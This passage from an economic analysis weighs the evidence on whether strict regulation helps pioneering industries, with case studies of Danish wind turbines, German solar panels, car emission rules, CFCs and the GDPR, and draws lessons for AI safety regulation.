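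Better methods haven't resolved the disagreement. A common worry is that causation runs backwards. For example, if struggling industries lobbied successfully against strict rules, strict rules would look good for productivity. Benatti and colleagues report that Cohen and Tubb found more support for the strong version in studies that used a statistical technique designed to deal with such problems. But Benatti and colleagues also cite a study by Hille and Möbius in which correcting for reverse causation made a positive effect insignificant.

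*Empirical evaluation of the Porter hypothesis* (Lah and Kotnik, 2025) reviewed the 84 most cited papers on the hypothesis from 2016 to 2022. These papers confirmed the weak version most often and rejected the strong and narrow versions much more frequently.

### How an industry can gain while most of its firms lose

Cohen and Tubb's contrast between countries and firms seems odd, because a country's productivity is made up of its firms' productivity. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found a similar contrast and offers an explanation in *Productivity growth, environmental policies and the Porter Hypothesis*. The study covers manufacturing industries in 17 countries between 1990 and 2009, with data on individual firms in 11 of them from 2000. When environmental policy became stricter, industries near the technological frontier had faster productivity growth for a while,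 and no industry had slower growth. Among individual firms, only the most productive fifth gained, and the least productive half lost.

In the firm-level estimates, the effect of stricter policy is proportional to

0.34 − 0.18 × gap

where the gap measures how far a firm is behind the most productive firms in its industry. The effect is positive for a firm at the frontier, reaches zero at a gap of about 1.9, and is negative beyond that.

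An industry can do better on productivity than its individual firms because the weakest firms close. The study's firm-level figures cover only survivors, while the industry figures also reflect firms that enter and leave. In a hypothetical industry, four firms have 100 workers each. A new rule leads the best firm to redesign its process and become more productive, but it reduces output at the other three. The weakest firm can no longer cover its costs and closes.

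| | Output per worker before | Output per worker after |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 10 | 10.5 |
| Firm B | 8 | 7.5 |
| Firm C | 6 | 5.5 |
| Firm D | 4 | Closed (would have been 3.5) |
| Industry average | 7 | 7.8 |

The industry's productivity has risen by about 12%, although only one of the four firms is better off. If firm D had stayed open, average productivity would have fallen to 6.75. If firm A hires D's workers and they become as productive as its own, the average rises to 8.5. But if nobody hires them, the industry's total output falls from 2,800 to 2,350, even though its productivity has risen.

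In 1998 China required firms in about half of its prefectures to cut their sulphur dioxide emissions. *Can Environmental Regulation Enhance Productivity?* (Lu and Pless, 2025) compares these firms with firms elsewhere, using data from 1996 to 2006. In less polluting industries, productivity rose by 5% relative to unregulated firms, but it changed little in heavily polluting industries. Some of the gain came from surviving firms that bought modern machinery and used fewer materials. The rest came from less productive firms closing and their workers, capital and sales moving to better ones. Private firms either improved or closed, while state-owned firms, which the government may have protected, did not improve as much.

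In both studies, the firms with the least to fix, or the most resources to fix it with, did best. That is encouraging for a government that cares about its industry's average productivity and has strong firms to take over from the weak ones, but less so for Europe, which has few leading AI developers. If a strict rule closed weaker European developers, many of their engineers and customers might go to American companies, which would then get the productivity gain.

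### Do firms move to laxer countries?

Instead of closing, a firm can move abroad. According to the pollution haven hypothesis, strict rules drive polluting industries to countries with laxer ones. Early studies found little sign of this, but they had trouble separating the effect of regulation from everything else that attracts industry to a country. Two reviews from 2004, which Ambec and colleagues discuss, concluded that the newer evidence, on balance, supported the hypothesis, but that the effect was too small to be the main influence on where companies trade and invest. Wages, transport costs and access to customers usually matter more.

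Software companies have less to move than steelworks do, so the effect could be larger for AI. But a developer that moves abroad must still follow European rules if it sells to Europeans.

### Are flexible rules better?

Jaffe and Palmer couldn't test the narrow version, which favours flexible rules, because in practice almost all American environmental rules at the time prescribed the method as well as the goal. The main exception was a programme for sulphur dioxide from power plants. In 1990 the United States replaced a technological standard with tradable allowances, so a plant could install equipment, switch to cleaner coal, or pay another plant to cut emissions instead.

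Ambec and colleagues describe research by Dallas Burtraw that found compliance was much cheaper than forecast. Power companies experimented with blends of coal, and the makers of cleaning equipment had a reason to improve it. Companies also moved responsibility for compliance from engineers to senior finance executives, who treated the allowances as assets to manage. In Sweden, a charge on nitrogen oxides introduced in 1992 had a similar effect. A study of 114 combustion plants found that they made extensive cuts in emissions at little or no cost, mostly because they learned to run their equipment better.

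The large cross-country studies found similar results. The OECD found that taxes and tradable permits were better for productivity than fixed standards. In the euro area, emission limits did the most harm to high polluters, and taxes and permits did less harm. Subsidies for green technology raised productivity after a difficult transition, but a subsidy is not an obligation, so this result is only weak evidence for the Porter hypothesis.

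The findings on innovation are different. Zhang and colleagues believe that their meta-analysis supports the narrow version, yet they also found that prescriptive rules had the most consistent effect on green innovation. Both could be true if prescriptive rules reliably force firms to develop something new, while flexible rules let them choose the cheapest solution, which may be an existing one, such as switching a power plant to cleaner coal.

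A tax or permit scheme also requires a measurable quantity. An inspector can measure a tonne of sulphur dioxide, but nobody has a comparable unit for the danger an AI model poses, so regulators can't easily copy these instruments, which have the best record. The closest option is probably a performance standard, which sets out what a model must not do and lets the developer decide how to prevent it. Lanoie's survey of seven countries found that such standards led to more innovation than rules that prescribed a technology. But flexibility has mostly lowered the cost of compliance without making it profitable. Even the American sulphur programme left power companies with a net cost.

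## Did countries that set environmental rules first keep the industries they created?

Most productivity studies follow firms for only a few years after a rule changes, so they don't show whether a country kept an industry decades later. Export data are slightly more useful. *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness* (Fabrizi, Gentile and colleagues, 2024) found that stricter environmental policy was associated with stronger exports in rich countries between 1990 and 2020, but this is an average over whole economies. A few industries are old enough to trace from the first rule to the present. These are famous cases and so a poor sample, and in some of them the government also paid large subsidies.

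### When one country's early demand becomes the world's

In *Indicators for Lead Markets of Environmental Innovations*, the economists Marian Beise and Klaus Rennings try to explain why some pioneering countries end up exporting their technology while others are left with products that don't sell abroad. They define a lead market as the country that first widely adopts a design that later becomes the world standard, whether or not it invented the technology. Japan was a lead market for the fax machine. France took up an online service called Minitel in the early 1980s, but other countries didn't follow, and the French eventually switched to the internet too. Beise and Rennings call such a country an idiosyncratic market. Its firms do well at home for a while and then lose their head start.

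They list five advantages that make a country's early demand likely to spread:

- **Price:** a large or growing home market makes the product cheaper, or local prices anticipate world prices, as expensive fuel does.
- **Demand:** the country meets a problem early that others will meet later. The Netherlands, for example, has more reason than most to worry about floods.
- **Transfer:** other countries watch it and learn from its experience.
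- **Export:** its conditions resemble those abroad, and its firms are used to exporting.
- **Market structure:** strong competition at home tests many designs and weeds out the bad ones.

Another problem is that competition alone creates little demand for green products. Someone who buys wind power gets the same electricity as before, while everybody shares the cleaner air, so strict regulation has to create the demand. Unless other countries then adopt similar rules, the pioneer is left with higher costs and a product it can't export. The exception is a product that also benefits its buyer, such as a machine that uses less water.

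Volkswagen tried both kinds of product at nearly the same time. In 1993 it introduced the Golf Ecomatic, which switched off its engine at red lights and used 20 to 25% less fuel. The car won environmental awards, but drivers found it strange and only 3,000 were sold. A diesel Golf with high-pressure fuel injection saved fuel and also accelerated better, and it was a great success. (Most new European cars now switch off at red lights, so the Ecomatic was mainly too early.)

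The theory explains past outcomes better than it predicts which technologies will succeed. Beise and Rennings counted German diesel injection as a success and thought diesel had good prospects worldwide. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that cheated emission tests. Over the next ten years, diesel's share of new cars in the EU fell from about half to roughly a tenth.

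### Danish wind turbines

By 1918, 120 Danish power companies were using windmills, which supplied 3% of the country's electricity. After the oil crisis of the 1970s, several governments paid for enormous turbines to fit into a system of large power stations. All of them, including Germany's GROWIAN, failed commercially. Danish firms instead improved small turbines step by step, and the generation they developed in 1980 and 1981 cut costs by about half. According to Beise and Rennings, Danish firms began industrial production five years before their competitors. When California subsidised wind power in the 1980s, these firms shipped thousands of turbines to Palm Springs.

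Much of what these firms knew wasn't written down. An engineer at one of them recalled that its three founding staff built their first turbine piece by piece and made the drawings afterwards. A competitor who obtained the drawings would have seen the finished design without learning the reasons behind it.

Denmark's wind turbine industry survived two cuts in subsidies. In the mid-1980s support fell in both California and Denmark, and Vestas, now the largest Danish maker, became insolvent in 1986 but recovered. In 2001 Denmark moved away from guaranteed prices for wind power, and a new government put its renewable energy plans on hold. Denmark installed 117 megawatts that year, compared with 2,659 in Germany. But by then Danish makers were selling mostly abroad. Exports made up 81% of Denmark's trade in turbines, compared with 10% of Germany's.

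The lead still exists, but it is smaller. The trade body GWEC (2026) reports that Vestas had installed 201 gigawatts by the end of 2025, more than any other company in history. In 2025 alone it installed 12.9 gigawatts, more than a quarter of the total outside China but only about 7% of the world total. The five largest suppliers that year were all Chinese. BloombergNEF's *Chinese Turbine Suppliers Seize the Spotlight* (2026) ranks Vestas seventh, the first time it has fallen out of the top five since the ranking began in 2013. In the 2010s, an industry brochure carried by EnergyBC put the Danish industry's share of new capacity worldwide above 20%. (That figure probably includes Danish factories owned by the German company Siemens, so the decline is less steep than it looks.)

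The Chinese companies owe their rank mostly to their home market, where they installed 93% of their turbines in 2025 and had almost no foreign competition. European makers held 94.5% of the European market, partly on merit and partly because of protection. *Chinese Wind Turbine Makers Mull Partners to Break Into Europe* (Mathis, 2026) reports that Britain, citing security, blocked a £1.5 billion turbine factory that the Chinese company Ming Yang wanted to build in Scotland. BloombergNEF found that the capacity Chinese makers brought online abroad grew eightfold in a year.

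Still, Denmark's advantage in wind, which began around 1980, remained valuable more than forty years later. Danish wind accounted for about 33,500 jobs in 2023, or 2% of full-time private employment, according to State of Green's *Developing a mature wind industry and value chain*.

### German solar panels

Germany's Renewable Energy Act of 2000 guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity. In 2008 the government justified the law partly by saying that "first-mover advantages" were already helping German exports. Demand grew as intended, with annual installations rising from 78 megawatts in 2001 to 1,500 in 2008. German production of solar cells rose from 33 megawatts to 1,450 over the same period (Rennings 2014, *Are there any first mover advantages for pioneering countries on environmental markets*).

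German factories were further from meeting German demand than those totals suggest. They exported much of their output, and foreign suppliers consistently provided over 60% of the panels installed in Germany, according to *The Co-evolution of Policy, Market and Industry in the Solar Energy Sector* (Quitzow, 2013). Japan was the largest producer of panels until 2007 and China was from 2008, so Germany never led. By 2010 Chinese factories had more than five times the capacity of German ones.

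Chinese companies bought much of their machinery from Germany. Local governments helped them get land and cheap energy, but until 2009 most of the money for expansion came from international investors, and the central government played little part. Quitzow therefore thinks subsidies from Beijing don't explain the Chinese industry's early rise. He also blames German mistakes. German companies were slow to use cheaper locations abroad, and nobody dealt with a silicon shortage that much of the industry had expected, even though Wacker, a leading silicon producer, was German.

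Germany still gained something. Chinese production made panels much cheaper, so German households could install more of them. German firms also kept a lead in the machinery for making panels and in inverters, the devices that convert a panel's current for the grid. Both industries grew out of older strengths in engineering, while the panel factories were mostly new ventures in eastern Germany that started with little more experience than their Chinese rivals.

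Germany has lost much of its solar industry. Q-Cells, the world's largest maker of solar cells in 2008, became insolvent in 2012, and a South Korean company bought it. The Swiss company Meyer Burger stopped making cells in the same German town in 2025. The Chinese companies Huawei and Sungrow are now the largest makers of solar inverters. Quitzow, Walz and colleagues (2014), including Rennings, concluded that a lead market at home is "no guarantee for long-term competitive success".

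### Was it the rules or the subsidies?

Guaranteed prices for green electricity are closer to a subsidy than to the kind of rule Porter had in mind. They pay people to buy a manufacturer's product, or a foreign competitor's, without forcing the manufacturer to improve anything. In the 1980s, California's subsidies benefited Denmark by paying for imported Danish machines, and Germany's subsidies later paid for imports in the same way.

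The subsidies mattered. Beise and Rennings found that wind power grew quickly in countries with guaranteed prices and slowly in those that made developers bid for contracts, such as Britain and France, no matter how windy they were. *Fostering a Renewable Energy Technology Industry* (2005) compares national wind policies and finds that manufacturers often succeeded at home before succeeding abroad. It recommends a large, stable home market and incentives to manufacture locally. Chinese solar companies are a big exception, since they dominated the world market before China had much of a home market.

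Denmark has a rule that resembles an AI safety obligation. Since the early 1980s, turbines have needed official approval before anyone can install them there, under a scheme that covers safety, energy and quality (IEA, *Technical certification scheme for the design, manufacture and installation of wind turbines*). Engineers at Risø, a national research centre, inspected the early models. They warned the builders of one turbine, made without drawings, that a bearing housing would slide out of place. The tiny company that built it got an expert review it could hardly have paid for itself.

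The scheme later led to common international standards for designing and testing turbines, which made it easier for Danish companies to export, according to India Education Diary's *Technical University of Denmark pioneer Danish wind turbine*. The university is now home to Risø, so it has an interest in this account. But the account is plausible, because Danish turbines would already have passed the tests that other countries adopted.

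Nobody can say how much of the Danish lead came from approval and how much from subsidies, because the two arrived together and Denmark at first paid grants only for approved turbines. The approval test would probably not have created an industry without subsidies, since few people would have bought turbines, and subsidies without the test might have paid for many turbines that fell apart.

### Who gained from clean car rules?

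Car emission rules are a better test of regulation itself, because they imposed a duty on manufacturers. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel by 1975. Lee Iacocca, then a vice president at Ford, warned that this would bring American car production to a halt. Porter and van der Linde cite his warning as an example of how industry exaggerates costs.

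Honda, a Japanese company that had only recently begun making cars, was the first to show that it could meet the 1975 standards without a catalytic converter, a device that cleans the exhaust. Its CVCC engine ignited a small amount of fuel-rich mixture in a separate chamber. The flame then spread into a much thinner mixture in the main cylinder, which burned more slowly and completely. Honda introduced the engine in the United States in the 1975 Civic and licensed the design to larger companies, including Ford.

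American companies mostly chose catalytic converters, which worked better as standards tightened. Honda gave up the CVCC in the 1980s, so its technical lead lasted a little over a decade. Honda's place in the American market has lasted much longer, but the 1973 oil crisis gave Americans another reason to buy small Japanese cars, so it is hard to tell how much the CVCC contributed. Japan also copied the American targets and in 1978 enforced a strict limit on nitrogen oxides before the United States did. Congress had postponed that limit and then loosened it.

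Some American firms gained too. Porter and van der Linde cite Cummins, which developed cleaner diesel truck engines in response to US rules and won customers abroad. Their example is weaker now, because in 1998 Cummins and six other manufacturers settled US government charges that their engines' software let emissions rise on the highway.

In 1990 California went further and required the largest carmakers to make 2% of the cars they sold there emission-free by 1998, rising to 10% by 2003. General Motors responded with an electric car, the EV1, and leased about a thousand of them. Carmakers fought the rule, and California weakened it several times. General Motors took the cars back and crushed most of them, and the established American companies gave up a head start of more than ten years.

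The main local winner from California's rule was Tesla, which was founded there in 2003, after the rule passed. Tesla earned money by selling credits to carmakers that had not made enough clean cars. In 2020, its first profitable year, credits from California and elsewhere brought in about $1.6 billion, more than twice its profit. Tesla moved its headquarters to Texas the following year. China meanwhile adopted a similar credit system, and in 2025 its largest electric car maker, BYD, sold more fully electric cars than Tesla. California's rule therefore helped create a major local company, but only after a long delay, and a foreign rival has since overtaken it.

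### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont, an American chemical company, was the largest maker of CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. After scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, DuPont opposed restrictions for years. It looked for substitutes but largely stopped around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely. In 1986 it began to support international limits. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and in 1988 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

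DuPont backed the rule largely because it had substitutes to sell, although in 1986 these were still promising candidates rather than finished products. Customers had no reason to pay several times more for them while CFCs remained legal. An international rule gave them one, and it also bound DuPont's foreign rivals. DuPont was large enough for its support to make such a rule more likely.

DuPont benefited, but it did not capture the whole market for substitutes. ICI, a British competitor, developed the main substitute at about the same time. Some customers no longer needed such a product, including Raytheon, which had a reusable cleaning agent. The substitutes also turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down. By then Chemours, which DuPont had spun off in 2015, had patented replacements for them. The business kept an advantage by being ready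 for each new rule, which requires repeated spending on research.

### What kept an industry at home?

Rennings revised his theory after Germany's experience with solar. He decided that he had emphasised demand too much and supply too little, and that a country should aim to be a "lead supplier" as well as a lead market. He thought the most important condition was that whatever makes the industry successful should be hard to copy or move. He found that going first tends to be an advantage in goods that need a lot of research, while followers do better in labour-intensive ones.

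Solar cells fit that rule badly. They need plenty of research, but equipment makers built the results into machines that anyone with enough money could buy. Panels are also easy to ship and to compare by price, and they need little maintenance, so the large factory with the lowest costs gets the sales. A wind turbine is huge and has to run for decades in bad weather, so its buyer cares about the maker's record and who will repair it. Both concerns favour a company with local suppliers and service teams.

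Different countries can also end up making different parts of one product. In a study of efficient coal power stations, Rennings and three colleagues found that the United States led until about 1980 and Japan led after that. China later dominated exports of simpler boilers, while Japan and Germany kept their position in the more demanding turbines.

AI safety methods have features of both industries:

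| | Danish turbines | German solar panels | AI safety methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know-how | Mostly in people and workshops | Built into machines for sale | Published tests are easy to copy; experience in running them is harder |
| Buyers' choice | Track record and service | Price | Track record for hospitals or banks; most others can't judge safety |
| Rivals' scale | Decisive mainly inside China | Decisive everywhere | A large developer spreads the cost of testing over more users |
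| Demand abroad | Needed foreign subsidies | Needed foreign subsidies | Needs foreign rules where the buyer doesn't benefit |

On balance, AI safety methods look more like solar panels than wind turbines. A developer can download a published safety test for free, which is easier than importing a solar production line from Germany. Staff who can interpret the results are harder to replace, but they can move to another employer, whereas Denmark's whole network of wind suppliers could not relocate. The closest equivalent to the wind industry is probably a long record of safe use in one demanding setting, together with the people who maintain the system there.

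AI safety measures, like environmental products, can benefit their buyers or mainly benefit everyone else. A hospital gains directly from a model that makes fewer mistakes, so a developer that learned to prevent mistakes under a strict rule at home could sell that skill in countries without such a rule. A safeguard that stops strangers from using a model to build a weapon does little for the hospital, so developers can expect to earn money from it abroad only if other governments require it.

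Countries with few leading AI developers could also specialise in testing other people's models, as Denmark's Risø test centre did with wind turbines, and build up experience that is hard to copy. This would work only if developers gave them enough access to the models and other countries accepted the results.

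## Did the GDPR strengthen European firms?

Turbines, solar panels and car engines are physical products, so the evidence from them may not apply to software. The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, is the closest large test of digital rules. It covers almost any organisation, including foreign ones, that handles data about people in the EU. Organisations need a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, for each use of that data. They must state the purpose in advance and collect only what it requires. People can see, correct and delete their data. Organisations must also assess risky projects, keep records showing that they comply, and report data breaches within 72 hours. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

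The GDPR's duties to assess, document and report resemble those in AI safety rules, and the EU adopted them before its main rivals. Dozens of countries have since passed privacy laws. But the GDPR also limits the use of data, which many digital products need. A duty to test an AI model doesn't take away anything the developer needs to build it, so a rule that only required testing would not cause some of the harm that economists attribute to the GDPR.

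### Why its effects are hard to measure

*Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) found that most studies show harm to companies, and more harm to small ones. The review also explains that a clean comparison is hard to find because the GDPR took effect in about 30 countries on the same day, which left none of them as a comparison group. Any other shock that hit Europe after May 2018 would distort many of the studies in the same way. Most difference-in-differences studies of the law use countries outside the EU as the comparison, but firms there that serve Europeans also had to comply, and some changed their practices worldwide.

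Comparing Europe with the United States can also mislead because investors can move money between them. Suppose each has 100 start-up investments a month, and the law leads investors to move 10 of them from Europe to America. A researcher would then count 90 in Europe and 110 in America, a gap of 20, although Europe has lost only 10. If the law instead made investors more cautious in both places, the comparison would understate the harm.

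The GDPR also makes its own effects harder to measure, because a visitor who refuses tracking can disappear from a website's statistics while still using the site. Goldberg and colleagues, whose work Johnson reviews, found that the visits and sales recorded by Adobe's analytics service fell by about 12% after the law took effect. An unknown part of that fall came from people who had refused tracking, so the researchers could conclude only that weaker marketing had caused a real loss of at least about 0.5%.

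### Fewer deals and fewer small suppliers

The best-known result is a relative fall in EU venture capital deals, in which investors buy shares in young companies. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021), by Jia, Jin and Wagman, compared deals in Europe and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After the law took effect, monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was 31% for ventures that relied more on data and 34% for early-stage deals, and it was also larger for companies that sold to consumers. A general European slump would probably not have produced this pattern, though a boom in American data companies might have.

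The estimate covers less than a year under the law, and the effect was larger in the first six months than in the following ones. Yet ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025) gives what appears to be the same figure as the relative fall in investment since the law was enacted, as if the effect had stayed the same. European investment kept growing until 2021, as Martin and von Grafenstein note in *Innovation and the GDPR* (2026), so the law would have slowed growth rather than caused a collapse. Europe was also far behind the United States before the law. Over the past decade, annual venture investment averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*.

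Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) used a more careful design in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* They measured how much worse data-heavy industries did than other industries in Europe, then subtracted the same difference in the United States. This removes shocks that hit all European start-ups, as well as booms in data-heavy industries on both sides of the Atlantic. In Europe's data-heavy industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2%. American investors also led fewer rounds, which could hurt start-ups more than the missing money because lead investors often provide advice and contacts. These data also end in 2019.

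The law also affected the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and traffic measurement. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2020) tracked the suppliers of more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after the law took effect, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU, and they were more likely to drop small ones. The published version (2023) puts the resulting rise in market concentration at 17%. Sharing personal data with a supplier had become legally riskier, and websites preferred to keep the big suppliers, the biggest of which, such as Google, are American.

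Within months, websites were using as many suppliers as before. Regulators had criticised the industry's practices but didn't fine it until the end of 2020. Johnson reports that both effects reappeared around a French enforcement deadline in 2021. Small suppliers' losses therefore seem to depend on whether websites expect regulators to act.

### The missing apps

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that about a third of the available apps left when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that became popular fell almost as much, which suggests that developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimated that the loss of new apps would eventually cut users' benefit from the store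 by 32%.

Kollnig and Binns, in a response published by the University of Oxford (2022), objected that the study blaming the GDPR for the loss of a third of Play Store apps had no comparison group, and that Google was cleaning up the store at the time. Google had announced new technical requirements in December 2017 and then removed outdated apps on a large scale for the first time. The store lost more than 116,000 apps in a single day in March 2018, well before the law took effect. Apple's App Store had no similar drop, though the law applied there too. Europe also accounted for less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be odd for a European law to drive out a third of its apps.

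Janßen and colleagues had considered changes in Google's policies and thought the timing didn't fit, but Kollnig and Binns replied that they had missed Google's clean-up of the Play Store. Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German developers is stronger evidence. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business, so it may understate the harm, but it doesn't confirm that the law removed a third of all apps. Even if the law did, this wouldn't show that European developers fell behind foreign ones, because apps from all over the world compete in the Play Store.

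### From new products to improved ones

The study closest to Porter's question is *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2023), which used an annual survey to follow 6,190 German firms between 2011 and 2020. In 2019, managers reported whether data protection rules had affected their firms' innovation. About 36% reported an effect, and most of those said it was negative. Blind and colleagues compared the firms that reported an effect with similar German firms that did not, which avoided the problem of foreign comparison groups.

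The affected firms' sales shifted from radical to incremental innovations, though their total income from new products didn't change significantly. Incremental innovations, meaning products new to the firm but already on the market, rose by 1.8 percentage points as a share of sales. Radical innovations, which were new to the market, fell by 0.9 points, a large drop given that they made up only about 2% of these firms' sales after the law took effect. Small and young firms accounted for much of the shift.

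Blind and colleagues see some support for the Porter hypothesis in this. The law made firms reorganise their data more thoroughly than they otherwise would have, which showed them how to improve existing products. But compliance also took up resources that they could have used to develop entirely new ones. Martin and von Grafenstein suggest instead that firms may have changed their products merely to make them legal, then reported the changes as innovations even though customers wouldn't pay more for them. Firms that said the law had hampered their innovation also sold more incremental innovations, so they evidently didn't think these made up for the harm.

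Neither explanation supports the strong version of the hypothesis, because the firms didn't cut their costs or sell more new products overall. The comparison also relies on managers' views of whether the law affected them. A manager whose new product had failed might have been more likely to blame the GDPR.

### Who received the benefits?

The law created demand for software that tracks consent and records how a company uses data. A lead market should produce this kind of industry. Johnson cites a count of 368 privacy technology suppliers in 2023, almost eight times as many as in 2017. IAPP's *Academic report*, a news item from a privacy professionals' association, mentions a 50% rise in investment in European start-ups working on privacy and security.

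But American companies came to dominate the market for compliance software. Martin and von Grafenstein attribute this partly to the GDPR covering American companies with European customers, which gave American suppliers many potential buyers at home. European suppliers faced a fragmented market, limited demand and a shortage of venture capital. The GDPR may have worsened that shortage if it drove American investors away from European start-ups. Foreign companies also benefited when Germany guaranteed prices for solar power, meeting much of the demand that the policy created.

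Better data management is another possible benefit. Cao and Kretschmer, whose work Martin and von Grafenstein discuss, studied large American financial companies. Five years after the GDPR took effect, those with more business in Europe had invested more in AI and produced more AI innovations that raised revenue. A plausible explanation is that AI needs well-organised data, and the law forced companies to organise theirs after years of postponing it. This resembles Ambec and Barla's model of managers who put things off. However, the study covers only 11 companies, all of them American. They could organise their data to satisfy European law and then use it under looser American rules, which most European companies couldn't do.

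Maex studied a broader group of companies and found a smaller benefit. The GDPR improved the quality of the companies' internal information, which made them more efficient. This gain was what Porter calls an innovation offset, but it covered only part of the cost of compliance.

One large European telecoms company did benefit from asking its customers for consent again. Godinho de Matos and Adjerid ran an experiment in which the company asked some customers immediately and others later. The share who agreed to at least some data collection rose from 57% to 72%, and the company earned more from the customers it had asked. It could have sent the same request without the law, but Porter would reply that it hadn't done so. The benefit depended on a long relationship with customers, which a start-up doesn't have.

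There is little evidence that the GDPR increased trust. Martin and von Grafenstein found only one study that tested whether people trusted organisations with their data more afterwards, and it found no increase. App downloads are more informative than survey answers. *Impact of the GDPR on the Global Mobile App Market* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tracked the most popular apps in Apple's App Store in 155 countries between March 2017 and April 2019. In an average EU country, the number of EU apps among the 30 most popular free apps fell from 9.4 before the law to 7.7 after it, while the number from elsewhere rose from 18.5 to 20.5. (The rest were of unknown origin.) After comparing these changes with those in other countries, Li and colleagues estimated that the law moved about 7% of the top-30 places from European to foreign apps.

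Li and colleagues think the law reassured people about unfamiliar foreign apps. The shift toward foreign apps was larger for free apps, which raise more privacy concerns than paid ones, and in categories that collect more data. It was largest in the countries most sensitive about privacy. European apps did no worse outside the EU, so a decline in their quality probably wasn't the cause. The estimate remained significant when they left out American and Chinese apps, which were becoming more popular anyway.

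If they are right, the GDPR increased trust, but foreign companies received the benefit. Europeans may have preferred local apps because they didn't know what a foreign company would do with their data, and a law that bound both equally weakened that reason. The benefit was small, about $62 million a year by their rough estimate, but any safety law that also covers imports, including the AI Act, could have the same effect.

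### Critics of the evidence who still find harm

Martin and von Grafenstein began their review expecting modest effects at most. They reject several of the best-known studies, including the one on Google's apps. They also criticise a study by Demirer and colleagues, who found that two years after the law took effect, European customers of a large cloud provider stored 26% less data than American ones, relative to earlier trends. Demirer and colleagues concluded that the law had raised the cost of data by about 20%.

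That calculation assumes that the GDPR makes storing data more expensive relative to computing with it. Martin and von Grafenstein point out that the law regulates both. They also find it odd that manufacturers cut back most, since software companies handle more personal data. American investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 while European investment stagnated, which could explain much of the gap. (European demand for cloud services was still growing fast.) Martin and von Grafenstein also doubt a study that attributed Europe's loss of clinical trials to the law, because it didn't account for the effects of Covid.

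Even so, they conclude that the GDPR has significantly harmed innovation in Europe and that European firms have gained little from its positive effects. Much of their evidence comes from German surveys. In one for 2019, 35% of companies said the law had complicated innovation and fewer than 5% said it had helped. In surveys since 2020 by Bitkom, a trade association for digital companies, between 56% and 100% of respondents said the law had caused innovation projects to fail or stopped them from being tried.

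These numbers are somewhat suspect because Bitkom's members have an interest in looser rules, and complaining about a law is easy. A company that abandoned one minor project also counts the same as one that gave up its best idea. Martin and von Grafenstein acknowledge that the surveys don't show how large the harm is, and that the effects researchers have measured are mostly small. For example, one study found that AI patenting by EU companies fell by 1.1% after 2018. Most of the results that hold up under their criticism are also negative, so a net negative effect is more likely than not, though its size is unknown.

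### Is the rule itself to blame?

Martin and von Grafenstein disagree about the remedy. Martin, a political scientist, wants to loosen the restrictions on collecting, using and sharing data. Von Grafenstein, a lawyer, thinks the law already permits much of what companies and researchers are afraid to do, and wants to make the law clearer.

There is good evidence for von Grafenstein's view. The GDPR mostly sets out principles and leaves the method to the organisation, as Porter and van der Linde recommended. But they also wanted rules to create as little uncertainty as possible, and the GDPR fails badly at this. Choosing its own method does little for a company that can't tell whether the method is legal and faces an enormous fine if it isn't. About 80% of German companies call legal uncertainty a major challenge. Economists at one European public institution had to limit their collection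 of online prices in case they accidentally picked up personal data from product reviews. Hospitals seem to find it easier to share clinical data in the Netherlands and Austria than in Germany, although all three countries apply the same law.

A law that requires consent will favour established companies even if it is clearly worded. In the telecoms experiment, only 3.5% of customers agreed to let the company share their data with third parties, and a start-up with few customers of its own may depend on such data. Compliance also has fixed costs, which a large company can spread over far more customers. In one survey, 74% of small and medium-sized organisations had spent more than $100,000 on compliance.

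Several studies found that the GDPR had larger effects in countries where companies considered the regulator strict, such as Germany, than where they considered it lax, such as Bulgaria. Weak enforcement limited both the harm to companies and the protection the law gave people.

| Result | Most likely cause | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer venture deals | Limits on data and uncertainty about compliance | Larger in the first six months; data end in 2019 |
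| Small web suppliers lose ground | Legal risk of sharing data, when websites expect enforcement | Supplier use recovered within months; the effects reappeared in 2021 |
| Fewer radical innovations in Germany | Resources spent on compliance, especially at small firms | Measured only up to 2020 |
| American lead in privacy software | Europe's fragmented market and lack of capital | Continuing |
| Foreign apps gain in Europe | The same protection for local and foreign apps | At least a year; data end in 2019 |

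The first three results could partly reflect the one-time work of rebuilding systems to comply. If so, complaints should have faded by now. Instead, the share of German information companies that said the GDPR hindered or prevented their use of AI rose from 13% in 2020 to 24% in 2024. The burden may have grown, or more companies may have tried to use AI and run into existing rules.

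## Does regulating first let a jurisdiction set the rules for others?

European firms gained little from the GDPR at home, but supporters of early regulation point to its influence abroad. That influence can matter commercially because a head start in compliance brings little advantage unless rivals later face the same obligation. Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the global spread of EU rules. Bradford (2014) argues in *Exporting Standards* that the EU often doesn't need treaties or threats to spread its rules, because foreign companies find it cheapest to follow them everywhere.

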